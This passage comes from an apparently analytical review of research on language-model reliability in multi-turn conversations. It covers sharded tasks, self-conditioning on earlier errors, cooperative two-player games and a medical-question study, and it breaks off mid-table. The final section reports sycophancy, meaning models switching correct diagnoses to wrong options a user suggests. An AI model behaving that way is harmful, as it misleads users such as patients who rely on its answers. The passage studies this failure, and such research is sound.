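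Liu and colleagues come close to conceding this when they compare the mediator with two memory aids, using GPT-4o-mini. Summarising the conversation raised the average from 53.6 to 54.7. Mem0, a program that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9. They conclude that forgetting is not the main problem, and write that the model in the split setting usually has the facts but can't determine how the user intends to apply them. That may well be right, but it contradicts their earlier claim that the information is missing from the conversation.

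The mediator's design raises the same difficulty. In theory, the mediator succeeds because it has learned a particular user's habits and can fill in what that user leaves unsaid. To identify these habits, another language model compares failed conversations with the single-message versions of the same tasks and summarizes the differences as rules. The researchers set aside five tasks of each type for this purpose.

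The rules they print as examples contain nothing about any one user:

- Collect all the numbers, relationships and details that the user gave, and ignore the assistant's replies and speculative examples.
- Start with the initial conditions, add events in order, and end with the original question.
- Replace vague references and wording with precise ones.
- Remove conversational leftovers such as "Oh" and "by the way".

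This is good advice for summarising almost any request. Another rule in the paper is that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. This rule does add information, because what a user's silence means may not be clear from the transcript alone. But it is still general, so a model could learn it in training or a developer could put it in the model's instructions. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated users in current benchmarks behave much alike, so the mediator had few individual habits to learn.

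Rewriting a conversation cannot add facts about the task that are missing from it. The mediator had only the transcript and a few general rules, yet it recovered 57% to 62% of the points each model had lost. At least that much of the loss must therefore come from poor use of available information. No information-theoretic limit prevents a larger or better-trained model from learning to use that information as well as the mediator does, but retained share differs little between model sizes, which suggests that size alone has not helped much so far.

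### What happens without the model's earlier replies

The mediator restates the task clearly, but it also removes the earlier conversation, so the model under test receives only the rewritten request. Some of the gain may come from removing the model's earlier mistakes from its input.

Liu and colleagues assume that once the intent is clear, the rest of the transcript has no effect on the reply. Their formula therefore treats *P*(*R* | *I*) as the same with or without the conversation. Laban and Hayashi's RECAP results contradict this assumption, because the earlier conversation still lowered scores after a final message had restated the whole task.

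*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tests this more directly, with five models. The researchers took finished conversations, kept every user message, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote its final answer again. On pass/fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) succeeded on this second attempt. The user's messages had not changed, so in most of these cases they must have contained enough information to solve the task. A few may have succeeded only because the model got a second try, since results varied somewhat between runs even at temperature zero.

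Deleting the replies also did damage. Of the 1,329 conversations that had originally succeeded, 195 now failed (15%). Across all tasks the average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100, and the effect varied widely:

- On software tools, scores rose by 22 points.
- On Python, they fell by 13, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts.
- DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points across the six tasks, while the other four models gained.

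A shorter transcript does not explain the gains. On a subset of 264 conversations, the improvement was 6.9 points with short replacements and 6.8 with filler as long as the original replies.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than it did with a single message. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation got about six attempts, which raises that figure, but it still shows that failures often depend on particular replies.

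Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, ran a similar test on the maths problems, with models ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. Accuracy partly recovered when they removed the models' earlier replies. In some of the conversations where this corrected the answer, the model had originally invented a detail and built on it for several turns. In another, an early reasoning error had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

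They also looked for this kind of carry-over in real conversations. A language model acting as judge found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In one example, a user who had received code for one method of data analysis asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

For the three most common types of carry-over, which made up 96 of the 104 cases, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. This result is partly guaranteed, since a model can't copy from replies that have been removed, but it shows that length was not the cause. In these cases the user had usually supplied the information the model needed, but the model followed its own earlier replies.

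But users sometimes refer back to what the model wrote. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a debugging conversation in which, on four turns, leaving out the model's replies worked better than keeping everything. Leaving them out failed on three other turns, where the user's message made sense only with the earlier discussion. The four turns where omission helped went even better with a rebuilt transcript that dropped the flawed reasoning but restated what the user had already tried.

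### Users who never say what they want

The entropy argument does hold when the missing information never appears. Suppose two people ask for a short explanation of inflation, one for a child and the other for a business report, but neither mentions the purpose. No model can tell from the request who wants which, and no single answer will suit both equally well. A larger model may be better at guessing which purpose is more common, but its answer will still disappoint the other person. Knowing a user's earlier conversations could help, as Liu and colleagues propose, but their experiments could not test this properly because every simulated user eventually disclosed the whole task.

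*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) turns single-message tasks into conversations in which the user reveals the request gradually and also revises it. If the user states the revision, the transcript contains everything the model needs. The difficulty is then working out which earlier statements still apply, which a model could overcome by interpreting the transcript better.

Even when users leave things out, the entropy is fixed only if the model just reads what they write. The model can also ask a question, and the answer becomes part of the conversation and reduces the uncertainty. Or it can decline to answer until it knows more, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to do in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. A theoretical limit on guessing therefore does not limit what a model can achieve in a conversation.

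### Two models that have to pool what they know

The simulated users in the sharding experiments might still be the main cause of the failures. They rarely object when the model makes a wrong assumption, and Liu and colleagues argue that this passivity lets the model drift away from what the user wants. If they are right, models should do much better with a partner who actively tries to solve the task.

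Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, test models without a simulated user. They object to simulated users partly because the roles are unequal, with the assistant making proposals and the user only criticising them. Real users are also hard to imitate because they often have only a vague idea of their goals. A better simulator could lower a model's score by imitating this confusion more realistically, or raise it by explaining things more clearly.

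Their alternative is a set of cooperative two-player games. Each player has private information that is hard to put into a short text, and the players share the goal of finding the correct answer.

- **Chess.** Each player sees a position from the same game, and they must decide which came first. Guessing succeeds half the time.
- **COVR.** Each player sees one image, and they answer a question about both, such as how many of the images contain a woman watching a child in a helmet.
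- **MD3 and Tangram.** One player describes an image, and the other picks it out of six photographs (MD3) or four geometric shapes (Tangram), or reports that there is no match.
- **Name-game.** Each player has a list of 9, 16 or 25 people with details such as employer and favourite musician, and they must find the one person who appears on both lists.

Eisenstein and colleagues then keep the amount of communication fixed and vary the number of turns. Each player gets 128 tokens in total. With two turns, each player sends one message of up to 128 tokens, and with sixteen turns, each sends up to eight messages of 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. Reasoning that a model does before it replies doesn't count towards the limit. The players don't have to use all their turns, because part of the task is to recognise when they know enough.

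Good players should never do worse with more turns, since they could always spread their two-turn messages over more turns. They should often do better, because a question can make a long description unnecessary. For example, a player who sees six photographs of birds can ask about the colour of the head, and the other player then doesn't need to describe the background.

More turns rarely helped. On both image-selection games, success fell for every model as the number of available turns rose, mainly because the players stopped too early. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had sixteen turns available on MD3, it used fewer than four on average, so the players exchanged less information in total than they had with two long messages. In one Tangram game, Qwen-VL 8B's description mentioned only a black and white pattern with diagonal stripes. The instructions told the guesser to ask for clarification if it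 wasn't sure, but it guessed immediately and was wrong.

It is unlikely that the models failed because a dozen words is too short for a useful message. Eisenstein and colleagues also ran games in which each message stayed the same length, so more turns allowed more words in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash still showed no consistent improvement on the image games.

The name-game is an apparent exception. Success rose substantially with the number of turns, but the players were mostly guessing, and extra turns gave them extra guesses. They would name a person, find that there was no match and name another. Eisenstein and colleagues compared them with a simple program that proposes a random person each turn without repeating itself. With sixteen turns, this program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. A rising score therefore doesn't by itself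 show that models are using what their partner tells them.

Reasoning had mixed effects. In chess, the Gemini models did clearly better with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the five main models to find the efficient strategy of counting the pieces, which works because pieces disappear during a game. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with reasoning fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen. Without reasoning, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3% over the same range, so reasoning and extra turns may be partial substitutes on this task.

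People do better on a similar game, though the comparison is rough. In earlier recordings, pairs playing a spoken version of MD3 succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used about 60 words per game between them. They had no limit on turns and never faced a "no match" case, but they had twelve distracting images, more than the models did. All the models had lower success rates, so they had room to improve by talking more.

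Passive simulated users are unlikely to explain all the failures, because both players in these games were trying to solve the task and could ask whatever they liked. Models can also leave themselves short of information, as the players did when they answered without asking for the missing facts, which happened often. We can't tell from these games how much better models would have done in the sharding test with a more active user, since that would require changing the user while keeping the tasks the same.

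These results are less informative about size. Eisenstein and colleagues report that the failure to benefit from more turns holds broadly across model scales, but they did not test several sizes from one open family. Qwen-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B come from different developers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash differ in more than their undisclosed sizes. The stronger Gemini models scored higher on several games, and Pro was better than Flash at chess (91.4% against 83.4% with reasoning and eight turns). But on the image-selection games, Pro's success fell with more turns, as it did for the small models. The newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends when the total budget was fixed. When message length was held constant instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash improved at chess with more turns.

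## Long runs of simple steps

In the tests described so far, a model had to work out what a user wanted or what a partner knew. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025, revised 2026), Sinha and colleagues remove both difficulties by telling the model exactly what to do at every turn and supplying all the facts. They then measure how long it can continue without a mistake. The paper has the clearest evidence that larger models can continue for more turns, and it also describes a weakness that increasing size does not fix.

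Some researchers had found that reasoning models solve short puzzles but fail on longer versions, and concluded that the models only appear to reason. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models start with the correct plan and follow it for many steps. They suspected that the models fail in execution, meaning carrying out the plan, and designed a task that tests only execution.

### A running total, one word per turn

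The conversation opens with a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each later user message contains one of these words. The model has to look up the word's number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32. If the user sends the words in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

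The user's words give the plan and the dictionary gives the knowledge, so the model has nothing to decide. In the main experiment, the models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Each Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model did the same 100 runs.

The researchers score these runs in two ways. *Task accuracy* at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share in which the model did the latest addition correctly, even if it started from a wrong total. Suppose the model replies 58 instead of 57 after "coach", then −6 after "doubt". The run counts as failed for task accuracy from "coach" onward, but the "doubt" turn is correct for turn accuracy because 58 minus 64 is −6.

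### From accuracy per step to the length of a run

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. It completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. The horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate *s*:

*p*ᵗ = *s*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *t* × ln *p* = ln *s*, and therefore

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

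For a success rate of 50%, ln *s* is −0.693. Dividing by ln *p* and rounding up gives these horizons:

| Accuracy per step | ln *p* | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.10536 | 7 steps |
| 99% | −0.01005 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | −0.00100 | 693 steps |

When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Improving from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to about 138. The same half-point improvement from 90% adds less than half a step. Short tests can therefore show progress slowing down while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing, which is the illusion in the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues add that the task lengths measured by METR, a group that tests AI agents, could keep doubling in the same way.

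The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of 69 steps at a 50% success rate, but only about 22 steps at 80%.

The formula assumes constant accuracy, no self-correction, and independent errors. Sinha and colleagues use it only for intuition, and accuracy does not stay constant in their data.

### Larger models last longer

All the models except the two with 4 billion parameters got the first step right almost every time. They differed in how long they stayed accurate, and in both families this horizon grew with model size. The gap between small and large models widened as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues see no sign of the gains shrinking, though they do not fit a formula to the trend because no family has more than four sizes.

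Still, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The actual result corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so the model must have become less accurate soon after its near-perfect start. Turn accuracy did fall as the conversation went on.

Part of the early drop occurs because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to repeat the number it looked up on the first turn and starts really adding on the second. But when tested on each skill separately, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. When the user sent numbers instead of words and the model had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. Models did much worse when they had to both look up each number and keep the total.

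Smaller models broke the required format more often, which explains some of the difference between sizes. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out the whole sum, such as 39 + 51 = 90, where only the total belonged. The researchers counted this as an error because the rules forbid showing working. Format errors make Qwen3-8B look somewhat less able to sustain long runs than it is, though they were not the main cause of failure.

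The models within each family differ in training as well as size, as described earlier. The different training of Qwen3-32B cannot fully explain the trend, though, because it appears in both families. The experiment is therefore evidence that scaling helps in the usual sense, where parameters and training compute grow together, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

It is less obvious why size should help, since the task needs no extra knowledge and even fairly small models can do a single step. A larger model may contain several internal circuits for the same operation, which average out each other's errors. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this by sampling many answers per turn from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one. This helped a little, but less than using a larger model did. Voting removes random errors, so the small gain suggests that the model makes many of its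 mistakes repeatedly when given the same transcript.

Larger models still have an advantage when models can reason. Without reasoning, no Qwen3 or Gemma model could handle even two words per turn. All of them could once Qwen3's reasoning was switched on and Gemma was prompted to write out its steps. At ten words per turn, performance fell again, and larger models lasted for more turns.

The researchers also kept the total number of steps fixed and varied how many the user sent per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse when the steps were spread over many small turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with very few or very many words per turn, and badly in between. So spreading the same work over more turns harms some models and not others.

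### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy on later turns could fall because the transcript gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, both happen at once. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, in the usual format, and chose what share of them contained an error. They then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

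If every earlier reply is correct, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of incorrect earlier replies rises, the errors also lower accuracy, because the length has not changed.

Both causes had an effect. Even when the history contained no errors, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. On this task, at least, scaling largely prevents the loss of accuracy caused by length.

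Scaling did not stop earlier errors from leading to later ones. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell for every model that answered without reasoning, including the three largest. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They say in one place that scaling does not reduce the effect and in another that it increases it. The second claim needs care because a model that scores almost 100% with a correct history has more points to lose than one that already scores poorly, so a steeper drop doesn't necessarily mean that it is more sensitive to errors. The results do show that the effect persists in models far larger than Qwen3-32B.

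The proposed explanation is that models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same ability to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why increasing model size doesn't stop earlier errors from leading to more.

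Larger models last longer in this task because they take longer to make a first mistake, even though they are no less prone to self-conditioning. The horizon only counts steps up to that mistake, and until then the history contains no errors, so self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon. Self-conditioning affects what happens afterwards, so it matters most in work that continues after an error, as most conversations and agent tasks do.

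To see whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory task, the researchers checked annotated records of failed agent runs for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They found similar behavior in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct is subjective in such tasks. An agent may also repeat an action because it hasn't found a better one, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the results from planting errors.

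### What reasoning changes

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Because only the reasoning setting changed, this is stronger evidence that reasoning removes the effect than a comparison of different models would be.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for completing a task, which may make them less likely to continue whatever pattern the transcript contains. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each new turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

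A further test with Gemma 3 shows that writing out steps is not enough to stop earlier errors from lowering accuracy. Gemma has no trained reasoning mode, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. It stopped doing so when its earlier steps were missing from the transcript, so they kept those steps in and generated histories whose written steps contained errors. Accuracy still fell as the errors increased. This test doesn't show which of the two reasons is right, because Gemma lacked a reasoning model's training and its earlier reasoning also stayed in the transcript.

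Asking models to check their previous total before continuing had mixed results. It helped Gemma at first, but the checks made every reply longer, so the model ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

To test whether old mistakes hurt performance, the researchers kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's input. The model did better the fewer turns they kept. The method suits this task because each total depends only on the previous one, the new word and the dictionary, but in most conversations an early message may still matter much later. Keeping fewer turns also shortens the transcript, so the improvement could come from less text as well as from fewer errors. The planted errors are better evidence of which of the two is the cause.

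### Long lists in a single message

A separate experiment measures how many steps a model can carry out in one reply. The user sends the whole list of words at once, and the researchers search for the longest list that the model adds up correctly at least 80% of the time. Because the model replies only once, the experiment doesn't measure reliability over many turns.

In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with reasoning. Developers have since released several newer generations.

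Without reasoning, model size made little difference. Neither Qwen3-32B nor Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could reliably add more than six numbers in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 had the same trouble, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. A reasoning model can write down intermediate totals instead of having to produce the final sum at once. In principle, a model could learn to add a list in parallel, so the researchers also tested multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices, for which a shortcut is much less likely to exist. Without written steps, even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices.

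### A ledger with 400 entries

The running-total task requires several skills, so a falling score does not show which one has failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates these skills, using the same four sizes of Qwen3 without reasoning and compressed to save memory.

The user sends 400 ledger records, one per message. Each contains a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model should reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model should mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stay in the transcript.

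Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. On the running total, however, even Qwen3-32B soon went wrong. The counter only goes up by one, while the running total requires a lookup and an addition at every turn. Serval sees no contradiction between the results, and warns against applying the counter result to harder arithmetic.

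The error rate for recognising duplicates rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half of a run to 11 per 1,000 in the second. However, when the original was only 5 or 40 records back, the model missed duplicates no more often late in the run than early on. The increase came from duplicates of originals 150 or 300 records back, which can only occur later in a run, and from new codes that the model mistook for old ones. Late in a run, more steps have passed, the transcript is longer and the model has more codes to remember, and the experiment does not separate these effects. A rising error rate therefore doesn't prove that the conversation has made a model worse at the same task.

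Larger models were generally better, but not in every respect:

| | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a counting error, out of 20 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Duplicate errors per 1,000 steps, after step 173 | too few runs left | 13 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The count includes a duplicate error only when it is the run's first error. The improvement from 8 to 14 billion parameters is well supported, but the further improvement to 32 billion is not, because it rests on five errors by one model and two by the other.

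The 32-billion-parameter model's mistakes were also spread less evenly across runs than the 8-billion model's. Five of its 20 runs contained a mistake within the first 25 steps, while six contained none in 400 steps. Only two of the 8-billion model's runs fell into either group. If this pattern holds up, a larger model could be better on average but harder to predict from one run to the next. However, the difference is not statistically significant under Serval's strictest correction, so the experiment needs repeating.

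Serval also planted an error partway through each run of the 8-billion-parameter model, the only one he tested this way. He changed the count in one of the model's replies to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. When he put the correct count in front of each later message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

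This failure resembles self-conditioning, but self-conditioning makes the model worse at the step itself. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors, models became more likely to get the next addition wrong. Serval's model instead copied one wrong value forward and then counted correctly from it, which Sinha and colleagues would score as a series of correct turns. A product could suffer from both failures.

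### Is length or error history to blame?

Serval's data suggest that accuracy can fall even without earlier mistakes. When he counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind, duplicate errors still became more frequent after step 200. This is only weak evidence, because the check relies on five late errors on each machine and he chose it after seeing the data. It is consistent, though, with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models lose some accuracy even with a correct history.

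Irrelevant text can also cause errors. When Serval put a block of it before each record, Qwen3-8B lost count in all 20 runs, though the text hardly affected its sums. In a shorter version of the test, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when he added more filler, and in none when he instead added an equally long reminder of the correct count. Prompt length alone therefore can't explain the difference. But Serval supplied the count himself, and most products have no independent source for such a value.

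Both causes also appear within a single long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separately varied how much of a partly written answer was correct and how long it was. The rest of the answer was less accurate when the existing part had more errors, and also when it was longer but had the same share of errors. Self-conditioning may therefore not require a conversation, though a conversation gives errors more time to accumulate.

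*LEAD* (2026) reports that splitting long algorithmic puzzles into separate steps, each with only the context it needs, helped models more than cutting off old text. This suggests that performance depends on which parts of the history a model receives, as well as on how long they are.

Long runs are still possible. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model carry out MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier results. By the horizon formula, a model needs about 99.65% accuracy per call to finish such a chain half the time. They made the exact arithmetic reliable by sampling each elementary operation several times and comparing the answers. They present the result as evidence against the pessimistic reading of compounding errors. The result shows what a model can do with this kind of support, which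 the models in the running-total test did not have.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan found that small models tend to repeat a failed tool call, though the tendency was weaker in the larger ones. In the SmolLM2 family, the only one he tested at three sizes, the probability of choosing the failed call again was 88% at 135 million parameters, 75% at 360 million and 48% at 1.7 billion. Across families, size did not predict this probability well. It was only 25% for Llama 3.2 1B, about half that of the larger SmolLM2 1.7B.

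To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. Most of the effect remained. Across his tests, the presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of it, and telling the model that the call had failed made little difference. Larger SmolLM2 models copied less, but they made no better use of the error message.

This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues, who found no benefit from size, but the two studies tested different ranges. Gumaan's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and Sinha and colleagues' smallest has 4 billion. Extending a straight line through Gumaan's six models would put the end of the effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that figure anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan gives the figure only to show how unreliable such a projection is.

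The studies also measure different behaviour. Gumaan tests whether a model repeats the same text, whereas in the running-total test the word changes every turn and the correct answer almost always does too. Larger models could stop copying particular mistakes but still make new ones when their history is full of mistakes. Testing one model family on both tasks, from under 1 billion to over 30 billion parameters, would show whether this happens.

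Their results on removing old text differ as well. Gemma did better with fewer of its earlier turns in its input. When Gumaan deleted failed calls from the transcript, the share of Qwen2.5-0.5B's failed calls that were exact repeats rose from 31% to 80%. He had set the model to always choose the most likely text, so returning it to the same situation produced the same call. In the running total task, every turn brings a new word, so the model never gets exactly the same input twice.

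### Why reasoning did not help when tasks came in pieces

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, but o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when they received a task in pieces. The most likely explanation is that in the running-total task, the user's messages and the dictionary determine the right answer at every turn, so a model can ignore its earlier replies and recompute the total. When a task arrives in pieces, the early turns lack facts that the model needs and can't work out by reasoning.

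In the running-total test, the software deletes the reasoning, so each turn adds only a number to the transcript. In the sharded conversations, the model's visible replies contain whole programs, plans and assumptions. These stay in the transcript even if the software deletes the hidden reasoning, and the next message may well ask the model to build on them.

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models can carry mistakes forward in conversation. But removing the earlier replies restored only part of the lost accuracy on their maths problems, so a model unaffected by its earlier mistakes would still have lost some accuracy.

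The comparison is also uneven, because Laban and Hayashi did not test o3 or R1 with reasoning switched off. Reasoning may have reduced some of the losses in the sharded conversations in ways the averages don't show. Running Qwen3 on the sharded tasks with reasoning on and off, and with planted assumptions in place of planted totals, would be a much fairer test.

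## Users who suggest wrong answers

In the running-total test, every message from the user was correct, so only the model's own replies could introduce errors. Real users also make mistakes. A patient may ask whether a correct diagnosis could be something else, and the model should then keep its answer, but it should change its answer if the patient suggests a better one. Researchers call agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*, but a model that never changed its answer would also be unreliable.

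*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, by Guo, Yan and colleagues, tests both kinds of failure on medical questions. It appeared in March 2026 and was revised in May. The 17 models are GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

### One new option per turn

The questions come from a US medical licensing exam (MedQA), Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and difficult real cases published in the journals of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Each open model answered 1,200 questions from each set and the two GPT models answered 400, all without writing out reasoning first.

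Guo and colleagues begin by showing the model only two of a multiple-choice question's options, the right answer and one wrong one. If the model chooses correctly, the next message presents another wrong option and asks whether the model will keep its original answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong options run out. The user never argues or claims that the new option is right, so the pressure is mild.

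In a second version, the researchers replace the right answer with "None of the above". The model should choose that option and then reject each new one. A third version lasts two turns. After the model correctly chooses "None of the above", the user suggests either the right answer or another wrong one. This tests whether the model changes its answer only when it should.

For the two longer versions, the score is the share of questions on which the model has chosen the correct reply at every turn so far:

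*C*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ (*k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₜ)

The sum runs over all *n* questions. For each question, *k*₁ is 1 if the model chose correctly at turn 1 and 0 otherwise, and so on up to turn *t*. One wrong choice makes the whole product 0, even if the model chooses correctly at later turns. Small chances of error compound, as they do in long runs of steps. With a 10% chance of switching at each turn, a model keeps its answer through three turns only about 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729).

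### Accuracy after all the suggestions

The table shows the two GPT models and the two largest models from three of the four open families. The figures are simple averages of the published scores on the three question sets.

| | All options at once | One new option per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.5 | 50.9 |
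| Llama 70B | 71.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama 8B | 56.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.0 | 49.4 |

GPT-5.2 lost between 0.8 and 2.5 points, depending on the question set, and GPT-4o lost between 5.5 and 16.8. Qwen 2.5 72B lost 1.0 to 5.2 points and Llama 70B lost 17 to 29, a difference that size can't explain because the two models are almost the same size.

Within families, larger models reliably start with a higher score but don't always finish with one. Qwen 2.5 72B finished well above the 7B model on all three sets. Llama 70B finished above Llama 8B on the two exams but below it on the JAMA cases (37.8% against 40.9%). On every set, Gemma 27B started above Gemma 12B and finished below it.

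Some models with fewer than 5 billion parameters gained accuracy from the conversation, which Guo and colleagues call counterintuitive. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, rose from 38.0% to 48.7% on MedQA. The design explains this fairly well, because the first turn offers only two options and even a model that guesses will be right about half the time. Narrowing the choice to two options raised this model's accuracy by 29%, to about 49%. A question counts as correct at the end only if the model also answered it correctly at the first turn, so to finish at 48.7% the model must have kept nearly all its correct first choices.

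The same calculation for Qwen 2.5 72B gives about 83% at the first turn and 70.8% at the end, so it lost roughly one correct answer in seven. The small model lost a smaller share of its correct answers but had far fewer to begin with. The final score therefore depends on both medical ability and resistance to suggestions, and a change in it does not measure either one alone.

Guo and colleagues call the overall loss a "conversation tax". Part of it probably comes from the number of decisions, since a model makes one choice when it sees all the options together and three or four when they arrive one at a time. Measuring how much the conversation itself adds would require putting the same pairs of options to the model in separate conversations and counting how often it gets the whole series right.

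Size may help more when users don't suggest wrong answers. In *MedKGEval* (2025), models take a patient's history and then make a diagnosis. Scores tended to fall in longer dialogues, perhaps partly because the cases were harder. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B held up better than smaller or specialised models, which often settled on a diagnosis too early.

### Three models that behave like coin flips

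The worst results in the experiment belong to Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They are also suspiciously alike:

| | MedQA | JAMA cases | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.0 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.9 | 12.8 | 13.4 |
| A coin flip at every turn | 6.25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The last row assumes four options per question on MedMCQA and the JAMA cases, which is what they have, and five on MedQA. MedQA is available with either four or five options, and the scores fit the five-option version. Four options require three decisions, which gives 0.5³, or 12.5%. Five options require four decisions, which gives 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

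The other tests show the same pattern. When "None of the above" was correct, these models finished at about 6% on MedQA and 12% to 13% on the other sets. In the two-turn test, they switched answers about half the time, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

Guo and colleagues treat this as a severe failure and as evidence that going from 8 to 32 billion parameters does not help, but it seems at least as likely to be an artefact of the answer format. The three models score 58%, 62% and 70% on MedQA when they see all the options at once, so one would expect some difference in conversation as well. Totals this close to chance would also require first-turn accuracy to be at chance, yet every model in the study did better with two options than with the full list. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model in the family, finished above chance, at 57% on MedQA.

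A model that always named the first option listed, for instance, would produce numbers like these if the options were in random order. Only the transcripts could confirm this. Until someone checks them, it is safer to leave these three models out of any conclusion about size. Without these models, the average loss of accuracy is about 7–10 points instead of 14–17.

### Keeping to "None of the above"

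Guo and colleagues also conclude that abstention falls most in the largest models. They report that the abstention rate on MedQA fell by 32.4 points on average, twice as much as accuracy did, and that GPT-4o's rate fell by 50 points on the JAMA cases.

These drops are measured from the wrong baseline. In the table of abstention results, the column for performance with all the options shown at once has the same 51 model scores as the accuracy table. The published drops therefore seem to compare how often a model still abstains at the end with how often it picks the right answer in an ordinary test.

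The paper's text points to the same mistake. It describes Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as near or below chance at abstaining when all the options appear together, which would mean roughly 20% to 25%. The table puts both above 60%. If the text is right, the two models' abstention rates may have fallen little or not at all, because Llama 70B still abstained on 26% to 33% of questions at the end and Qwen on 19% to 46%.

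The final levels do not depend on the faulty column. The next table lists them with the results of the two-turn test, again averaged over the three question sets.

| | Still abstains after all suggestions | Switches to a wrong suggestion | Switches to the right answer |
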